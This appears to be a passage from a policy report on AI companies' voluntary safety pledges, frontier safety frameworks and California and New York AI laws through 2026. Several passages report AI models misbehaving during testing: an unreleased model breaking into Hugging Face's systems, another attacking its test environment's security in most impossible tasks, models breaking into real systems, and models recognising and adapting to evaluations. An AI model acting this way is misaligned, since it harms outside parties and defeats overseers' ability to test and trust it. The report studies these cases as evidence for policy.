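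At first, there was little sign that the pledges had made legislation seem less necessary. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, said he would build on them, and Nextgov's *Biden* (2023) reported that members of Congress from both parties still saw a need for legislation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licences for the makers of highly capable models. Smaller competitors worried that costly rules would protect the leading companies from competition.

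In October 2023, about three months after the companies made their pledges, Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI companies to share safety test results with the federal government. This made part of what they had promised compulsory. It only modestly supports the "building block" answer, because the White House was already working on the order before the companies signed. Congress passed no comparable law, and nobody can say whether it would have done so without the pledges.

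### Scoring the pledges

Jennifer Wang of Brown University and three colleagues made the first comprehensive check of whether companies had kept these pledges, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. By then 16 companies had signed: the original seven, then Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken word for word from the pledges, such as whether the company had a program to detect insider threats. For each indicator, they gave a company one point or none, based on what it had itself published by December 31, 2024, and not on leaks, news reports or outside analysis.

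Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 76 percent. This is modest agreement, since two people guessing at yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. The whole team then discussed the disputed scores and traced much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the pledges, which do not specify what a company must do to have "empowered" its trust and safety team.

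The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45. Two extra months can hardly explain the gap, and the researchers suspect that the pledges suited the first group's business better.

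Watermarking was the best-kept commitment, at 92 percent, but half of the companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent, still the highest figure for any commitment. Excluding the 32 points given to companies with nothing to watermark lowers the average for the whole study from 53 to 50 percent. Public reporting came next at 64 percent, then research on societal risks at 55 and information sharing at 53. Red-teaming and work on society's problems each averaged 35 percent, and rewards for outsiders 34.

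The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score, whether that average is 17 percent or 23 percent. The study gives both figures, and the difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets no points for weight security in the text but full marks in the tables.

### What the scores cannot show

A zero means the researchers found no public proof. Only the sixth commitment, on reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they did, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights.

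Companies could earn some points easily. All 16 got one for belonging to a consortium run by the government's AI Safety Institute, whether or not they shared anything there. Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The researchers also scored each company's flagship model, even though the July wording may not have covered those of companies that trailed the leaders.

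The study's biggest limitation is that it has no baseline. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but all the AI companies in this study had signed. Nobody had scored them before July 2023 either, so the scores do not show whether the pledges changed anything. Some of the behaviour certainly predated the pledges. OpenAI had brought in outside experts to red-team GPT-4 months before it signed, and in 2021 Adobe and Microsoft had helped found the main industry group for labelling the origin of images. The researchers recommend that companies report what they did within six months of making such commitments, partly to clarify what they would have done anyway.

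### Did companies keep the promises that paid?

Kak predicted what companies would agree to promise. The study's scores for individual indicators allow a rough test of which promises they kept.

| Part of the pledges | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Describe what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| State what the model should not be used for | 15 |
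| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Have outsiders red-team the model | 8 |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-team for all the dangers listed in the pledges | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Under the commitment on public reporting, every company described what its model could do, which the study attributes to market forces, since such descriptions are also advertising. Only five published safety evaluations, which might put customers off. Information sharing followed a similar pattern. Every company joined a forum, which required little of them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the AI Safety Institute test their models.

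Business interest explains other results less well. Companies have strong commercial reasons to stop rivals from stealing their weights, yet they scored worst on that promise. Secrecy is probably the main explanation, but it cannot explain the low score for rewarding outsiders who report problems, since a reward only attracts reports if people know about it. Oddly, no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, though doing so would have been good publicity. On the whole, companies were more willing to publish what made them look good than what might embarrass them. Business interest predicts fairly well what they disclosed, but the study cannot show whether it also predicts what they did in private.

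### The Seoul commitments

On May 21, 2024, during an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories came from more countries than those of the White House commitments. Besides the leading American developers, they included Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025.

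Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024), a company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it would keep the risks below them, and state what it would do if a model reached one. It pledged not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the risk enough. The signatories also reaffirmed all eight practices from the White House pledges, in nearly the same words.

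This promise was more serious than anything in the 2023 text, which did not commit a company to hold back a model. But each company set its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors" such as its government. It could withhold sensitive commercial information, and it could change its approach if it explained the change publicly. Outsiders could check with confidence only whether a company had published a framework on time.

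At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

### Who met the deadline

Four more companies joined later. The British government updated its list of signatories on February 7, 2025, three days before the deadline (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has tracked what each company published. By December 2025, it had counted twelve frameworks from the 20 signatories (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). The names below come from METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

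| | Published a framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| Later four | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. Around the deadline, xAI had published only a draft and Nvidia had published nothing.

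Ten of the original 16 companies published a document more or less on time. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, applied a stricter standard and found that only six had fulfilled every part of the commitment. Meta and xAI had both published something but were among those that fell short. The Midas Project gave six companies an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-minus, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

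The most recent check is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine leading companies and uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven of the nine had signed at Seoul; DeepSeek and Alibaba had not. Five of the seven had published frameworks, but Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not, almost sixteen months after the deadline. The index lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own answer to a survey, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress.

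Publishing a safety framework was an easy pledge to keep. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the twelve published frameworks and found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice from every framework would have scored 54 percent, three times the median of about 18 percent.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approaches a danger threshold, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text contains no exception for competitors' actions, but it lets companies revise their approach if they give their reasons. A company that openly made pausing depend on its competitors may therefore have kept to the letter of what it signed.

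### After the change of administration

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on the day he took office, January 20, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* reported that this ended the duty to share test results. The binding rule had lasted less than fifteen months. The 2023 pledges remained in place because nobody withdrew them and, without legal force, they could not be repealed. By their own terms they should still apply, since Congress has not regulated the same issues, although a company could argue that newer state or European laws have replaced them.

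Prem Trivedi of New America, a think tank, told FedScoop that he expected the new administration to put much less pressure on companies to be open about their training and risks. Around the beginning of March 2025, Anthropic removed several of the 2023 commitments from its website, apparently without notice. They included promises to share information about AI risks and to research bias, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. The Midas Project noticed the removal within about a week. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said that the company still intended to honour its commitments (People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025)).

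The deletion does not show that Anthropic stopped doing what it had promised. Anthropic received praise in the compliance study published later that year for a web page that matched its commitments with its actions, and it was still updating its account of them in July 2026. But a company bound only by its own public statement can quickly remove it, and the public learned of this deletion only because a small nonprofit was monitoring the page.

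Companies did not immediately cut back their Seoul promises when the threat of American regulation receded. The deadline for those promises fell three weeks after Trump's inauguration, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published frameworks that February. Washington did not ask the leading companies for comparable promises until the September 2026 accord. Laws made outside Washington may have helped sustain the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute observes that five companies, including xAI, published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the European Union and the United States approached.

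## Safety frameworks, test reports and restricted releases, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each written a frontier safety framework before they promised one at Seoul. In a framework, a company states which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do if a model acquires them. When it releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a report on how it tested the model and what safeguards it added. These documents are the closest thing AI developers have to the safety prototypes of the 1970s.

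### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the improvement of AI itself. It is concerned with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds. A model reaches *High* if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches *Critical* if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model would reach this threshold if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

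Before releasing a model, OpenAI's staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best tools available, because an attacker would do the same. If the results are unclear, they can order slower work, such as laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Top management can overrule the group, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

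OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model it rates High, and even during development for one it rates Critical. It also promises to publish what it tested, the results for each kind of ability and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may leave out details to protect trade secrets or safety.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no figure for what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter ailabwatch, complained that OpenAI had not specified how much assurance it needed, so the document was not much of a commitment. The government's air-bag standard, by contrast, set limits on the forces on a dummy in a 30 mph crash.

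### One safety claim, step by step

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had rated a model Critical for the first time. The model, Astra, received the rating because of its hacking ability. OpenAI was about to release Astra and claimed that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the main evidence for both statements and leaves further detail to the system card.

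There is strong evidence that Astra is dangerous. It scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On that test, Astra discovered and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

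OpenAI ran these tests itself, but it had some reason to avoid a Critical rating, which meant delay and expense. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has since backed the rating. It reported on December 1 that Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start.

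The claim about safeguards is harder to check. OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, and Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the requests, ran the test and judged the result good enough, and its framework sets no minimum refusal rate.

About one request in twelve still succeeded. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried five times would have more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses software that screens conversations and looks for abuse afterwards, so the actual risk may be much lower, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

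OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. Earlier in the summer, during a hacking evaluation, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI therefore gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none.

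That is a large improvement, but even after a hundred tests without an attempt, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Astra may also have recognised the test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this problem.

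In August, OpenAI promised that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The British institute's test in December confirmed those capabilities, but with the safeguards switched off, so it provides no evidence that the safeguards work.

### Did the framework hold OpenAI back?

The framework constrained OpenAI to some extent. On August 7 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work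 it monitored. These measures were a real burden, but the Hugging Face break-in contributed at least as much as the framework to the two-week pause.

The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it did not do so in time. The company was still rewriting the document on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it rated Astra Critical and approved the model's safeguards under the old version.

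OpenAI therefore worked out what a Critical model required when it already had one and wanted to release it. It continued smaller-scale work on Astra throughout August. Whether this work broke the promise to halt depends on when Astra reached the threshold and when the safeguards became adequate, both of which OpenAI decided.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for more capable models. If its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer). The May edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

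In October 2024 Anthropic loosened some details of its safety framework. It replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold, and lengthened the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six. The company's running record of changes (Anthropic, 2026) also lists cases in which it had not followed the first version exactly. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance.

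In May 2025 Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard for its third safety level. It began applying that level's safeguards to models the same month. Anthropic said that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal the model. That is plausible, but the company relaxed the standard just as it needed to meet it.

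On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the company's unconditional promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

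Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- It had found the thresholds ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- No company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

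Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect in July 2026. Under it, the company will delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. These commitments do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safety measures, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

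Anthropic has changed its definition of "highly capable". In February a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. By July Anthropic had specified that steady progress would not count, even if AI tools were making it much faster than it would otherwise have been. The company said it wanted to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had found difficult to define. Under the narrower definition, Anthropic must delay a model in fewer cases.

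In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word by withdrawing its promise to pause. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it made the change openly, before the promise would have required a pause. But such a promise is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew it because it expected to be in that position.

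Anthropic's retreat resembles GM's on air bags, since both companies cut back when regulation became less likely. Anthropic names the political climate as a reason. Unlike the carmakers, it did not use its voluntary measures to argue against a rule. It wrote that outside bodies should judge the safety of all the leading developers, possibly under national regulation.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed

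Under a clause it added in April 2025, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a high-risk model with safeguards, though it had previously ruled out anything above medium risk. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the limit in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas the new levels describe what the model can do without them. But OpenAI did stop tracking persuasion as a severe risk, and now relies on its usage rules to prevent political manipulation.

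On November 18, 2026, OpenAI described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures are much more specific than most of the 2025 framework, and an auditor with access could check them.

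Google DeepMind introduced its framework in May 2024, basing it on "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In the third version, Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed the definitions of those levels to focus on the threats that need the strictest treatment, and explained in more detail how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

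All three companies have made some of their safeguards depend on what other developers do. Anthropic and OpenAI now also rely more on judgement. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached one threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Relying on judgement may well improve decisions, since a fixed test can quickly become obsolete, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken its own policy.

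### Late reports and low grades

Companies have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a report on it in August. By October 2026, OpenAI was issuing an addendum to Astra's system card for a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, according to OpenAI's *Safety* page.

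A late report can still be informative, but customers are already using the model when it appears. The first two cases also show how much labels matter, because each company decided for itself that its model was "experimental" or not at the frontier.

Independent graders have given the frameworks poor marks. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, compared them with standard risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In 2025 it rated Anthropic at 35 percent, OpenAI at 33, Meta at 22, Google DeepMind at 20 and xAI at 18. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel, which grades companies' wider safety practices as well as their frameworks, gave no company better than a C-plus in December 2025.

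These grades measure how far companies meet the graders' standards, not how likely their models are to cause harm. SaferAI's method also depends on what companies have written down, so a careful company with a brief framework could score worse than one that ignores its own detailed framework.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not offer it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic was demonstrating that its product was dangerous and that the company could be trusted to hold it back, whereas Ford and GM had built safety showcases to demonstrate that a car could protect people.

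Anthropic's defenders can point to the sales it gave up and to outside evidence that the danger was real. Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the British institute's small test network, although that network was weakly defended. OpenAI later took a similar precaution with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company also warned customers that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, a warning unlikely to help sales.

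Sceptics can reply that refusing to sell a model is the best way to advertise its power. OpenAI attracted the same suspicion in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The test results make it hard to dismiss Mythos in the same way, but a company with good reasons for caution may also want publicity.

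The announcement had a larger effect on the government than most safety showcases do. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces a June 2 executive order to the announcement. The order disclaimed any intention to create mandatory licences, but ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which temporarily ended public access to them. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch in July.

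The Center, a liberal think tank, calls this a licensing system in all but name. The administration also had other quarrels with Anthropic, including a legal fight with the Defense Department that began in February, so the model's abilities may not fully explain the export controls. Even so, officials used Anthropic's announcement as grounds to act rather than leave the industry alone, as a government had done with GM's electric Impact in 1990. In both cases, the company that gave the demonstration was among those burdened by the government's response.

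### Compared with a safety car

| | Safety cars of the 1970s | AI models and their test reports |
|---|---|---|
| What the public could buy | Nothing like the prototype | The tested model, sometimes with different settings |
| Main measure | Survival in a crash at a stated speed | Often a test the developer wrote |
| Who ran the main tests | For the American sedans, an independent firm under government contract | Mostly the developer |
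| Could the product recognise a test? | No | Possibly |
| Who was at risk during a test? | People at the test site | Potentially anyone the model can reach online |

The first difference favours AI companies. Carmakers never had to sell their prototypes, but AI companies have normally built the safeguards described in their system cards into products on sale, and the cost is part of running those products. Test results do not always reflect what customers can use, though. For example, OpenAI's hacking scores for Astra reflect a level of access that ordinary customers do not get.

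The crash tests provided better measures than AI tests do. Engineers disagreed about test dummies, but they could all drive a car into a wall at 50 mph, and that test stayed equally hard from year to year. AI tests quickly become too easy for new models. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the test could not show how much further its abilities went. OpenAI built a version from newer flaws, but that version is internal, which makes comparisons with other companies' models difficult.

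Some cars have also behaved differently in tests. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. Engineers had written that software and investigators could find it, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to.

AI testing can also harm people not involved in it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, and Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios. A regulator who demands more testing of dangerous abilities must therefore also ask how securely companies run the tests.

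### What outside testers add

Government institutes can use tests that the developer has not seen, and they do not profit from a good result. The British institute's work on Astra helped confirm what OpenAI had reported about the model's hacking ability. But a test of one model reveals little about the company's internal security or how its managers make decisions.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine the whole company. Most outside assessments rely on public information, and when a developer gives testers confidential access, it can heavily influence the timing and scope of the tests and the publication of the results. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, the best that current practice achieves, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At the second,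 which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor paid by the company it examines may go easy on it, and that a change to a model can make parts of an audit out of date within days. They therefore want continuous monitoring, other ways of paying auditors, and a government-backed body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

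Anthropic now voluntarily publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company must examine a report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and may publish their disagreements. In February 2026 Anthropic said that none of its current models required such a review, though it was running trials. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review.

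## What AI companies did about binding laws, 2023 to 2026

In 2024 California's legislature tried to make safety frameworks and tests compulsory for the developers of the largest AI models. Letters from companies and their trade groups about this bill and later ones show that some used their voluntary measures to argue against binding rules, while others did not.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The bill's main duties, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) summarises them, would have made developers:

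- write a safety protocol, secure the model and be able to shut it down completely, all before training it
- assess before release whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk
- hire an outside auditor to check that they were complying

A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the definition of covered models. A developer whose model caused serious harm or threatened public safety could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence.

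The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had already promised to test their models and hold back any whose risks they could not reduce enough, but they had not agreed to compulsory audits, penalties or a state board.

### Who opposed it, and why

Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained in June that Wiener was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, argued that developers would stop publishing weights if the law held them responsible for what other people did with the models. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reports that Google warned California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop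 AI, and that Microsoft also wrote to legislators. More than 130 startup founders said the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", although very few startups could spend $100 million on training a model. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted that the bill would hinder investment.

OpenAI announced its opposition to the bill on August 21. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the safety duties but said almost nothing against the duties themselves.

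On the same day, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The company had asked for changes a few weeks earlier, and legislators had made many of them. They removed a proposed regulatory division and most of the state's power to act before a model had done harm, which left the bill weaker than the one Wiener had introduced. Anthropic also pointed out that the public could not verify whether companies, including Anthropic, were following their voluntary frameworks, and that nothing prevented a company from making misleading statements about its tests. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also said that California should probably pass the bill.

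### The pledges as an argument

Opponents of the bill cited the voluntary commitments. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), business groups urged the Assembly to vote no and support a national approach, and said many of their members had signed the White House pledges for that reason. After the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other business groups mentioned the pledges again when they asked Newsom for a veto. One of these groups was the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The groups said they would support "something similar" in California the following year, by executive order or by law.

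OpenAI also listed the pledges among the federal efforts it supported. It described them inaccurately, as part of an executive order that it had "signed on to". The pledges came before the order, and companies do not sign executive orders. OpenAI added that the pledges had "reinforced our existing practices", which suggests they had not required it to change much.

Saunders and Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, used the same pledges to argue for SB 1047. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they wrote that AI developers had "already largely agreed" to what the bill required, and that it would make developers show they were keeping their word. They also said that GPT-4 had been released in India in violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures. Their argument is fair for testing and safety protocols, but it leaves out the liability and shutdown provisions, which the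 business groups attacked most.

The pledges probably had little influence on the outcome. They take up a sentence or two in letters that are mostly about liability, published weights and cost. Newsom (2024) did not mention them when he vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a model was used in a risky setting. He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols.

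Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with his signing a law a year later that had the same computing threshold and lighter duties for smaller companies. The new law's much lighter requirements probably better explain why he signed it. Opponents had offered the pledges as part of an alternative to SB 1047, but there is no evidence that Newsom accepted them as one.

### What SB 53 made compulsory

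After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how to regulate frontier models. Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on their report, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In a California State Senate press release, Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning those of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

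| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training, with state guidance | The company writes, publishes and follows its own |
| A model that poses an unreasonable risk | No release | No ban |
| Outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

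The full duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, and they can use a system card to do this. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers.

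SB 53 is the clearest case of AI companies' voluntary practice becoming law. Anthropic supported the bill before it passed, writing that it would "formalize practices" that many leading developers already followed. It said that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety programmes. SB 53 made the promises to publish safety information compulsory, but left out the Seoul promise to hold back a model that was too dangerous.

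SB 53 also lets companies weaken their frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and the law required only that it publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a vague framework is safer for the company. The maximum fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's requirements, and a smaller percentage for larger companies.

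Several of these limits were concessions to opponents. Before the final vote, legislators dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists Anthropic as a supporter and lists no other leading developer on either side. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, another trade group, said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further.

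### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it gave them 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. As passed, it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

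### OpenAI's request to count agreements as compliance

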